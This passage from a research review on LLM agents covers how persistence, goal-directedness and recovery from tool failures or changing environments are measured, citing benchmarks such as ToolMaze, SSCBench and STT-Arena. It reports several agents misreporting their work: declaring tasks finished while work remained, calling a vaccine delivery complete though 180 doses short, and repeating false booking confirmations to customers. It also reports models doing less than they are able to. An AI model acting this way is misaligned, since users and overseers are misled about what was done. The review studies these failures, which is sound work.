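| What a random agent would choose from | R | P |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of text | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
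| Five valid calls, one of them useful | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Two plausible calls, one of them useful | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Five valid calls, three of them useful | 0.6 | 0 |

An experimenter should therefore set R before looking at the results. They could run a control agent that picks at random from the valid calls and count how often it gets closer to the goal. If the harness leaves only one valid call, R is 1 and the agent's choice provides no evidence.

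Lee and McShea also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same during a journey, but an agent's transcript grows with every call, and in Gumaan's small models a recorded failure made repetition more likely. P for the first ten calls may therefore not hold for the next ten. Plasticity covers only journeys that reach the goal, so if an agent gives up on most of its long tasks and finishes only the easy ones, its Q may look excellent.

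### Correcting for ability

An agent that keeps sending malformed requests to the second provider also gets a low P, even if it is trying everything it can. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls ability a possible confounder.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model with itself. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

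goal-directedness = (achieved − random)/(attainable − random)

"Achieved" is the model's average result, "random" is the result of acting at random, and "attainable" is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, and random choices give 15 cm on average. A model that can measure the blocks accurately could reach 17 cm but builds a tower of 16 cm, so its goal-directedness score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model that could reach only 16 cm builds the same tower and scores 1, which means it is fully goal-directed even though its tower is not the tallest possible.

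The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, and the model was told in its instructions that repeated readings would help. With one reading of each, a 9 cm block measures taller than a 10 cm block about 23 percent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces that to about 1 percent.

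To find out how tall a tower each model could build, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors of the same size to the heights of its blocks and picking the two that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model would have achieved if it had measured as carefully in the tower task as it did when estimating one block.

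Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when the measuring was part of a larger task, and most of them then chose worse blocks than they could have. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

Three other tasks used the same method. In one, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. The last task combined building with measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

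Transcript length does not fully explain the shortfall, even though models often do worse as their input grows. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when its instructions included "really go for it", and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement can hardly improve a model's ability to measure blocks, so this suggests that ability wasn't the only limit. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its ability.

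The method's estimate of ability assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, but a model can also cut corners on a small task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block only three times, although readings were unlimited, and submitted the average. If a model is careless on both kinds of task, the method underestimates what it could achieve and scores it too high.

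The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from taking a ninth reading. A low score could therefore reflect a competing goal rather than a general lack of effort.

### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Everitt and colleagues also gave the models a setback. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed once it reached a certain height. They then told the model that strong winds had caused the collapse and that it could stop or start over.

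In one run from September 2024, a tower built by a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo collapsed at five blocks. The model replied that building might not be feasible in such wind, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower collapsed at 11 blocks, but the model started again and stacked all 15. Among the non-Gemini models, those that built higher after a collapse also scored higher on goal-directedness.

GPT-4 Turbo had just stacked five blocks without trouble, so inability to stack them can't explain why it stopped. Stopping may still have been reasonable. It had received a message that the wind was making construction very difficult, and giving up is the right response if the wind would knock down every tower. A better test would vary the message, with the wind dropping in some runs and getting stronger in others. An agent that weighs its chances would rebuild more often when the wind drops, while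 one that quits after any setback would stop in both cases.

Counting repetitions can overstate persistence. Everitt and colleagues also used the number of readings in the height task as a sign of goal-directedness, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. They reported the median to limit the effect of these loops and acknowledged that the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

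### Tests of newer models

Everitt and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now several generations old. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's responses. Later studies have used different tasks, but several also separate what a model can do from what it does.

The closest parallel is *AllocBench* (2026), which tests how models spend a limited budget on kinds of items that may or may not come up again. It is wise to wait and see which kinds recur. In an abstract version with coloured draws, four models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, waited for this evidence more than 70 percent of the time. When they faced the same decision about which scripts to save while solving problems with tools, all four failed. In their written reasoning for that version, they focused on the current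 problem and hardly mentioned the budget until it had almost run out.

This resembles the missing height readings, but it may have a different cause. Everitt and colleagues' method requires that the model understand how its small skills fit into the larger task, and their transcripts suggest that their models nearly always did. The models in AllocBench may not have recognised that the two problems were the same, which would be a failure to apply an ability but not necessarily a lack of effort.

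*R³-Bench* (2026) gives models several problems with one shared budget. It identifies a set of problems that a model could have solved within that budget, based on how much of it the model used when working on each problem alone. If the model stops too early on a problem from this set, the benchmark attributes the failure to under-investment rather than a lack of ability.

Stopping early is also common in long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of the 1,050 tasks in the main evaluation of *SkillHorizon* (2026), and in 746 of these failures it ended the run itself by submitting a final answer. In one task it completed 11 of 81 pages, which showed that it could do the work, but stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. At that rate, all 81 pages would have taken about 1,270 attempts, which is within the limit. In a smaller set of 50 tasks, running the model in a different harness,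 Codex, reduced unsuccessful final answers from 38 to 8.

An agent can also stop because it doesn't know how to go on. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71 percent of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Two of the models could usually carry out the route when they were given it, so their main difficulty was finding the route rather than persisting.

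In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79 percent of unresolved runs ran out of time and only 19 percent ended early. Running time is a poor measure of progress, however, because how long an agent keeps going may depend more on the model than on the state of the task. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which had coding agents write programs that play video games, found that the choice of model was the best predictor of how long most agents worked.

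### Competing definitions

Researchers who study agents use "persistence" to mean several things. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) define goal persistence as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles by adapting one's strategy. They distinguish it from intelligence and want regulators to limit it. They propose measuring it from a model's internal activity but report no measurements.

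*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence more simply, as the tendency to keep working until a task is complete. Cai and colleagues consider an agent persistent if it continues until a separate program has confirmed the required number of distinct, valid items. They kept the individual items fairly easy so that failures would be less likely to reflect a lack of skill. Even so, Claude Code and Codex, running models from early 2026, each succeeded in only three of nine tasks per condition when the target was 100 items.

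Whereas all of these definitions measure only how much an agent persists, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) scores commitment to a goal against an optimal agent, which gets zero. Scores are negative for models that switch goals too soon and positive for models that hold on too long. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had biases similar to humans', while other models were at both extremes.

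The definitions disagree about an agent that calls a dead price tool until its step limit runs out, although a second provider is available.

| Source | What persistence or goal-directedness requires | The agent with the dead tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McShea | Approaching the goal more often than chance | Not persistent |
| Everitt and colleagues | Achieving what the model's own abilities allow | Not goal-directed, if it could have used the second provider |
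| Boddy and Joseph | Adapting the strategy while keeping the goal | Not persistent, because the strategy never changes |
| Cai and colleagues | Continuing until a program confirms enough valid items | Not persistent, because the calls add nothing to the count |
| Lee and colleagues | Tending to keep working until the task is complete | Arguably persistent |

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so an observer can't tell whether the mouse is searching or wandering.

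The same thing happens to the formulas when no provider has the share price. No call can bring the agent closer, so R and G are both zero and P is zero for every agent, however sensibly it behaves. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the attainable result equals the random one, so the formula divides by zero. Giving credit for stopping and reporting the failure, as ToolMaze and STT-Arena do, solves this by letting a good agent do better than a random one even when the original goal is unreachable.

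Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is that the persistence score depends on how finely the goal is described. An agent that takes a price from an unreliable blog has made progress toward emailing a price, but perhaps none toward emailing the correct price. Under the stricter description, fewer than six of its calls count as useful, so its persistence score falls although its behaviour is the same. They conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

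This is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer an unknown goal from behaviour, but less so for an experimenter who writes the goal into the prompt and decides in advance what counts as progress. The resulting score depends on the chosen description, but two agents tested on the same description can still be compared. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that Everitt and colleagues' approach could, in theory, deal with some of their cases, because it takes ability into account.

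### When does a fault-injection test count as evidence?

An agent may also fail to correct an error because nothing has revealed it. Experimenters often test recovery by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a chosen failure. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such tests can mislead. The researchers ran five agents through 1,191 faulty runs of customer-service tasks, and added a fault to a task only if the agent had first solved it without one. This rules out the simplest ability-based explanation for a failure, that the agent could not do the task.

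In one fault, an agent asks an airline's system to change a booking, and the system reports success but changes nothing. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has relied on a false report. Whether it also ignored evidence depends on what it had seen by then. If it had looked up the booking again, it would have seen the old flight.

For an observation to count as evidence against the false report, He and colleagues require that it

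- comes from a source at least as authoritative as the report;
- concerns the same booking;
- concerns the same request, and not an earlier or later change;
- is independent of the injected fault; and
- is enough to contradict the report, given what the agent already knows.

The agent must also have received this evidence before it first used the false information. In the main set of 141 runs with the false confirmation, agents relied on it in 101. They had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of these. In 27 they saw it only afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it, so it would be wrong to report these 84 runs as cases of ignoring the evidence.

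Agents that never saw the evidence are still partly at fault, because He and colleagues included only cases in which an agent could have checked in time. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the booking first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged booking in its 30 runs and relied on the confirmation every time. It failed to check, which calls for a different remedy than failing to believe what it had read.

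Small details of the setup affected how often agents checked the booking. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, agents read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61 with the cue. They relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Another fault provides much stronger evidence that agents can overlook a contradiction. It changed a return flight's date to one before the outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same tool result. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

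He and colleagues also distinguish three things that people call recovery. Prevention means never relying on the error, revision means ceasing to endorse it later, and repair means undoing its effects. Of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 ended with the agent no longer endorsing the false confirmation. Of the 17 in which it saw the booking in time but relied on the confirmation anyway, 14 ended with the agent still endorsing it. A test of only the final message would count those 26 runs as successes, although taking back a false statement doesn't change the customer's flight. Recovery rates from ToolMaze and another benchmark are therefore comparable only if both count the same kind of recovery.

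Automated judges have trouble with these distinctions. He et al. compared several judges with human reviewers on 120 faulty runs. One of the better judges identified most of the agents that had relied on a fault, but it found the exact step where they first did so in only 45 of 88 cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of the 30 agents that hadn't relied on the fault. A judge may therefore detect that something went wrong in a run but attribute to the agent an error it avoided.

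## Do agents find another route when a tool fails or the situation changes?

An agent can take another route only if one exists, so a fair test needs a list of the available routes. Zhu and colleagues built their ToolMaze benchmark, published in June 2026, around such a list. For each task, a language model first assembled tools into a graph whose arrows show which tools need results from others. The researchers listed every valid route through the graph, then had a model turn the graph into an ordinary request. They kept the task only if another model could reconstruct the graph from the request alone.

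ToolMaze has 400 tasks, which draw on 270 simulated tools for areas such as travel, finance and smart-home devices. Each task has five versions, one in which every tool works and four that each contain a different kind of failure: explicit transient, explicit permanent, silent transient and silent permanent. An agent may take at most 25 steps.

The tasks fall into four levels, depending on what an agent can do when a tool fails.

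| Level | Way around a failed tool | Valid routes per task | Average calls per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | A substitute for a single step | 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | A different series of tools, which replaces a whole series | 2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Several branching points, each with alternatives like those at levels 2 and 3 | 6 on average | 11.0 |

When an agent calls one of several interchangeable tools, ToolMaze makes that tool fail and keeps the others working, so there is always another route at levels 2 to 4. If ToolMaze chose the faulty tool in advance, an agent that happened to call a substitute first would never encounter the fault.

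One level 2 task involves controlling smart-home devices. In the version with a permanent explicit failure, the tool that sets a light returns an error and would do so on every later call. One model switched to the alternative tools and finished the remaining steps. Another neither retried nor switched, and it also skipped a check of a device's status, although the tool for that check still worked and every valid route required it. In a level 4 finance task, which is closer to the share-price example, the tool for market quotes failed permanently. One model got the quote from another source and completed the task, while another gave up without trying any alternative.

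### Measuring recovery

ToolMaze reports three measures, including a success rate and a recovery rate. The success rate is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the task, or stops properly if the task has become impossible. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent encounters the fault. It is the share of those runs in which the agent retries a temporary failure until it clears, takes another valid route, or stops because no valid route exists. An agent can recover from a fault and still fail the task because of a later mistake.

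The third number, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. For a successful run it is

cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed)/(calls made)

counted from the first faulty response to the end of the task. An agent that needs four more calls and makes five has a cost of 0.2, and one that makes eight has a cost of 0.5. A run that meets the fault and fails costs 1.

The average cost makes weak agents look better than they are, because a run that never reaches the fault counts as zero. The recovery rate doesn't have this problem. After silent permanent failures, for example, Qwen3.5-397B had an average cost of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.73, although Claude recovered about three times as often. Qwen failed 94 percent of these tasks, so its average cost would have been at least 0.94 if it had always reached the fault. It must therefore have failed at least 23 percent of the tasks before reaching the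 fault.

### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two prompts. The standard prompt instructs the agent to complete every part of the request and to take every fact from a tool, and doesn't mention failures. The other prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and notes that different combinations of tools may do the same job. It instructs the agent to consider whether each result makes sense, and to stop and report the problem if nothing works.

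With the warning, the models' average recovery rates were:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 81% | 38% |
| Silent failure | 28% | 18% |

Recovery from silent failures was about 37 percentage points lower on average than recovery from explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent failures, partly because the recovery rate for explicit permanent failures was already low and could not drop as far.

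The 38 percent is more informative than the 81 percent about whether agents find other routes. It covers cases in which a retry can't work, so the agent has to go around the broken tool or, at level 1, stop. The 81 percent is weak evidence because repeating the call is enough when a failure is transient.

The warning made a large difference even for simple retries. After explicit transient failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49 percent of tasks with the standard prompt and 75.5 percent with the warning. It completed about 77 percent when nothing failed, so the warning almost eliminated the effect of the failures. A few lines of text can't have given the model the ability to call a tool twice, so its failures under the standard prompt are better explained by the gap Everitt and colleagues measured between what a model can do and what it does.

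However, the warning also describes what to do, so scores with it partly measure how well a model follows recovery instructions. Scores without it are a better guide to what an agent does when nobody has anticipated the failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the warning helped especially after silent transient failures, raising the success rate from 7 to 43 percent.

### Knowing when there is no route

When a level 1 tool fails permanently, an agent that carries on has to skip the missing step or make something up. In one task, a tool that converts dates and times failed this way. One model stopped, but another called the tools that came next.

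Without the warning, models rarely stopped properly, with success rates of 1 to 9 percent on level 1 tasks that had an explicit permanent failure. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 21 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 39 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60 percent.

An agent can also become too quick to stop. With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 86 percent of explicit permanent failures at level 1, where stopping is correct, but from only 5 percent at level 3, where another route exists. Without the warning, its level 3 rate was 11 percent. The warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 quicker to stop without making it better at finding another route. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rates were much closer together, at 45 percent for level 1 and 41 percent for level 3. Averaged over all four levels, the two models had similar recovery rates of 44 and 48 percent, so similar averages can come from very different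 behaviour.

### Why a substitute is easier than a detour

Most models recovered best at level 2. These are the recovery rates of four models after explicit permanent failures, with the warning:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45% | 73% | 41% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 71% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 28% | 64% | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 61% | 35% | 34% |

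Level 2 is easier than level 1 because an agent can succeed by trying a second tool that does the same job, without having to conclude that the task is impossible.

The drop from level 2 to level 3 is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline at the higher levels to longer chains of calls and more combinations to search. But tasks at levels 2 and 3 both have two valid routes, and the routes at level 3 are only about one call longer. Level 3 tasks also aren't much harder when nothing fails. Under that condition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 74 percent at both levels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81 percent at level 2 and 79 percent at level 3.

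A more likely explanation is that a level 3 detour makes the agent discard successful work. Suppose an agent can message a colleague either by looking up an email address and sending an email, or by looking up a chat account and sending a chat message. If the email tool fails, the address the agent found is useless because the chat tool needs an account name, so the agent has to start over by looking up the chat account. At level 2, it can often give the same input to a different tool and leave the rest of its plan unchanged.

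Routes at level 4 are almost twice as long as at level 2, and each branching point can have its own fault, so an agent may have to recover more than once. Models also did worse at this level when every tool worked, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completing only 61 percent of the tasks. Its level 4 results therefore reflect the length of the tasks as well as the difficulty of choosing between routes.

### Does recovery improve with model size?

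Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models by number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks, but only 4.88 points in recovery. They conclude that recovery doesn't automatically come with size and may need its own training.

The conclusion may be right, but six models are weak evidence for it. They come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The two Qwen3.5 models are a cleaner comparison because they belong to the same series, and one has about 11 times as many parameters as the other. Each model attempted the fault-free tasks twice, and the larger Qwen completed an average of 43 percent, compared with 40 percent for the smaller. The larger model's average recovery rate was 3 points higher than the smaller's with the warning and almost the same without it. Within this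 series, size made little difference to either ability. The steep rise in task success comes largely from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed about 75 and 69 percent of the fault-free tasks, and their developers may have just trained them better to use tools.

The recovery rate also has less room to rise. With the warning, even the smaller Qwen3.5 recovered from 81 percent of explicit transient failures, while no model did well on silent permanent ones. An average of one score near its maximum and another near its minimum tends to change slowly, even if the underlying ability changes.

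*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models from the same series, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. To make the mix of faults resemble what developers encounter, the researchers collected problem reports and other discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol. About 91 percent of the classified faults were permanent, and 71 percent were explicit errors. The researchers treat this mix as a stress test because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that goes away.

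Each model attempted 25 tasks three times in each of three harnesses, with and without faults. A language-model judge scored the results out of ten. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 when the researchers injected faults, and the larger model's score fell by at least as large a percentage as the smaller model's.

The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than the data support. The best estimate of the difference between the two models is close to zero, on a scale where 1 means that faults do not reduce the agent's performance, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the data are also consistent with a large benefit from size. Iannillo and colleagues also can't confirm the ToolMaze finding that recovery lags behind general ability, because their two models did about equally well without faults, scoring 8.1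 and 8.4 on the runs they completed.

After 1,302 failed calls, agents next called a different tool in 57 percent of cases, called the same tool again in 21 percent, and made no further tool calls in 22 percent. The 57 percent may overstate how often agents look for another route. Most of the failed calls came from a harness that asks the model for a new list of calls in every round, so a different tool may have come next simply because it was next on the list. In the other two harnesses, agents switched tools after only 33 percent of failures.

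Switching wouldn't have helped much anyway, because in most runs a permanent fault affected the first tool call and every later one. ToolMaze always leaves a working route at levels 2 to 4, but these agents often had none. One agent told the user that it couldn't use a map search and offered to try a different approach. It scored zero on every measure, although such a response would probably count as recovery in ToolMaze. Some of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 was therefore unavoidable.

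The number of tool calls is an equally poor guide to recovery. In *ToolGym* (2026), another test with injected failures, weaker models made more tool calls than stronger ones, and models that used tools more didn't necessarily succeed more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most robust model.

### When the situation changes

A change in the situation can also block an agent's plan while every tool still works. In STT-Arena, a benchmark by Hui and colleagues, the simulated world changes partway through each of 227 tasks. The change can depend on time. For example, the booking period for a hotel room may end while the agent is still planning. It can also depend on place, as when a warehouse goes into lockdown and stops making deliveries, or on both, as when an outage at one hub disrupts stock across a region.

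Nobody tells the agent about the change. The requests are written to avoid hinting at it, and the agent's instructions advise it to query the environment before acting but don't warn that the environment may change. The agent finds out when a call fails or when it rechecks something. It can also question a simulated user, who reveals certain details only when asked directly.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35 percent of the tasks. It completed 42 percent of the easy ones, which need at most one corrective action, and 24 percent of the hard ones, in which one change can cause others and the agent has to rebuild its whole plan. When Hui and colleagues removed the changes from the tasks, all four models they compared did better, so the low scores are at least partly due to the changes.

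Models coped fairly well with a missed deadline, a vehicle at the wrong depot, or cars that had moved to another part of town. They did badly when the order of priorities changed, when new rules closed a route, or when one failure led to others. This fits the ToolMaze results, in which models could often replace a single step but had trouble when a failure affected several steps.

To choose a good alternative, an agent also has to know why its first approach failed. In one STT-Arena case, an agent was booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule required the passenger to have a transit visa. The booking tool reported that the passenger was ineligible for the route. The agent first treated this as a formatting error and retried with different versions of the passenger's number. It eventually tried connecting through Frankfurt instead, but the same rule applied there.

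Another agent found a suitable alternative but didn't check whether it was enough. It had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic, but a failure at the main warehouse made the stock there unusable. The agent switched to a second warehouse, sent the 320 doses available there, and declared the task complete. A third warehouse held 200 doses, enough to cover the remaining 180, but the agent never checked its stock. Counting only changes of route would class this as successful replanning, even though the clinic was more than a third short.

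STT-Arena also has 30 impossible tasks, and most models did better on these than on the easy ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52 percent of the impossible tasks. As with GPT-5.5 in ToolMaze, a high score may mean that a model can recognise a dead end, or just that it gives up readily. To tell which, one has to look at the model's results on solvable tasks too.

The same caution applies to a small model that Hui and colleagues trained to replan. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful runs that another model had edited to remove blind retries and add missing checks. They then trained it further with rewards for completing tasks. Its overall success rate rose from 11 to 27 percent, matching the much larger GLM-5.1. This is evidence that training can make up for size, though the researchers generated the training tasks in the same way as the test tasks. Impossible tasks make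 up only 13 percent of the benchmark but account for about 43 percent of the gain. Success on them rose from 10 to 64 percent, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the easy tasks.

### When the agent receives a notification

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets experimenters control how much the agent learns about a change. Agents work in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages and a calendar. Time passes while the model is writing, so a message can arrive between the agent's decision and its next action. The harness adds notifications to the transcript before each model call. By default, these cover important events but not minor ones.

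In one task, a user who is going to view a property with a friend asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The agent has to notice the reply and act on it, but the user has already said what to do. STT-Arena is more demanding because its agents have to discover the change and also work out how to respond.

Other Gaia2 tasks add random tool errors and irrelevant events, such as spam emails, to test whether an agent can keep to its plan when it should. An agent that replanned after every new message would be responsive but would do badly on these tasks.

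GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the highest overall score, 42 percent. The score also covers tasks that test searching, handling ambiguous requests and working with other agents, so it is not a rate of successful replanning.

Notifying agents of changes probably matters a great deal, because an agent that doesn't replan may be able to use new information but fail to look for it, as in the clinic-booking experiment by Kadu and colleagues.

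STT-Arena checks the final state of solvable tasks, while Gaia2 checks the actions that changed something, such as sending a message, and lets agents look things up as often as they like. These are sensible ways to test whether agents finish their tasks, but neither benchmark scores how often agents revise their plans. A low score could therefore come from an agent that never reconsidered its plan or from one that reconsidered it constantly and chose badly each time.

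### Do revised plans work better?

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) made replanning a separate step to study its effect. They gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. The model first wrote a plan of a few subgoals, then attempted them one by one. After each attempt, a language-model judge decided whether the agent had reached the subgoal. If several attempts failed, the harness prompted the model to assess whether the plan could still work. The model then either continued from where it was or wrote a new plan, which it could do only once.

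After one round of replanning, the agents reached substantially more of their subgoals and completed substantially more of their tasks, but their plans looked less like those of human experts. In plans written in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 61 to 56 percent. In plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, that share fell from 68 to 59 percent, and the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2 to 15 percent.

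Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the website helped the models write plans they could carry out. Similarity to a human plan is a poor test of replanning, because a revised plan can be useful for reflecting what the agent has learned about a particular site, even if an expert would have written something different. Some of the steps missing from the revised plan may also be ones the agent had already completed.

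The improvement may not come entirely from better plans, however, because replanning also gave the agents another attempt, and extra attempts help by themselves. In STT-Arena, models succeeded considerably more often when Hui and colleagues gave them eight independent attempts at each task and counted the best, although even the strongest model stayed below 50 percent. To isolate the effect of a new plan, an experimenter would have to compare it with a second attempt at the old one.

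A good plan doesn't ensure success either. When Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano, their main test model, plans based on experts' annotations, it completed only 36 percent of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17 percent with the same plans and gained very little from replanning. About 41 percent of Gemini's actions had no effect on the page, so it often couldn't follow a new route any better than the old one.

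## Why do agents repeat failed calls, or stop when they should try again?

Agents sometimes keep repeating a blocked call instead of trying another route, and sometimes give up when a retry could work. Some models make the same one of these mistakes after almost every kind of error. The way a failed call appears in the transcript partly explains these mistakes.

### How often do agents repeat themselves?

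Kraishan's benchmark, Loud/Quiet, injects a single fault into tasks such as managing files or booking travel. A tool times out, disappears, has a parameter renamed, or returns a wrong value. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted 24 tasks under each condition. After the fault, the models called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 percent of runs with a missing tool and 22.2 percent of runs with a wrong value. The rates for the other two faults were between these.

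Few of these runs contained loops. The agents made three or more identical calls in a row in only 0.8 to 1.8 percent of runs, so they usually changed something each time. Some of the calls may have been unrelated to the fault, since a task can require several calls to one tool, and Kraishan gives no figure for runs without a fault for comparison. The experiment's design also makes loops less likely, because a timeout affects only one call and an identical retry would normally work.

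The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs. But noticing a fault was only weakly linked to recovery once Kraishan controlled for the type of fault and the model. Models that reason at length before acting changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often than ordinary models from the same family, but they did not recover more often.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much more exact repetition in *SciAgentGym*, a set of 259 problems with tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They examined what agents did after each of 6,617 errors. The median model tried a different action after only 32.9 percent of errors. The "loop escape" rate, the share of errors not followed by an identical call that also failed, was 35.7 percent.

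Together, these two figures suggest that agents made an identical retry after about 67 of every 100 errors, and that about 64 of those 67 retries failed. Changing the call wasn't reliable either. The next call worked 6.6 percent of the time when agents kept the tool but changed the arguments, and 15.3 percent of the time when they switched tools.

The two benchmarks' results differ partly because Shen and colleagues count one identical retry, whereas Kraishan requires three identical calls in a row. The errors differ too. Many tool errors in science problems come from mistakes in the agent's own call, such as a missing parameter, and will recur until the agent fixes the call. Shen and colleagues also tested many weaker models, mostly from 2025. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per problem and solved 23.4 percent, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3 percent.

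Agents that repeat steps sometimes complete the task anyway. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports that an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and still completed 14 of those 44. On 100 map-reading tasks, it repeated steps in 64 and completed only 3 of those 64.

### Planning one step at a time

Agents may be more likely to repeat calls when they choose one action at a time. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave four models the same questions and tools in two modes. In one, the model chose each call after reading the result of the previous one. In the other, it wrote out all the calls first, and the harness ran them and asked the model for a new plan only if a call failed.

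The table shows how often a model repeated a call with the same arguments while answering questions that required searching Wikipedia.

| Model | One step at a time | Whole plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Otani and colleagues limited the search tool to returning only the top result. With this tool, Gemini-3-Flash repeated calls in 66.9 percent of cases when it worked one step at a time and in 13.9 percent when it worked from a whole plan.

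In one example, Gemini-3-Flash had to find out which of two film directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. Working one step at a time, it searched for Schlesinger's occupations using three wordings, all of which failed, and then repeated the third. When it planned ahead, it also failed several times, but each new plan covered both directors, and it moved on to Albert before returning to Schlesinger with a more specific search.

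Otani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A model that plans ahead makes fewer separate decisions, so it has fewer chances to retry without thinking. It also has to write a complete plan for reaching the answer, which may lead it to reconsider its approach. Having fewer chances to retry can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B also worked one step at a time and almost never repeated a call.

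The effect of repetition on accuracy also varied. On one set of database questions, Gemini-3-Flash answered 69 percent correctly when working one step at a time and 85 percent with a whole plan. GPT-5-mini, despite its repeated Wikipedia searches, scored 59 percent one step at a time and 61 percent with a whole plan.

### What a recorded failure does to a small model

Gumaan tested directly whether recording a failure makes a model less likely to repeat it. The experiment stops an agent just before a step, when the transcript holds the instructions, the request and the calls that have worked so far. Gumaan then chose a call that would fail at that step, such as a contact search that labels the person's name "contact_name" when the tool expects "name". Gumaan made these calls by breaking correct ones in fixed ways, so every model faced the same mistakes.

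The models didn't choose any actions in this part of the study. Gumaan calculated the probability that a model would write the failing call, first with the transcript as it stood and then after adding the call and its error message. The corrective gain is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + (a, o))

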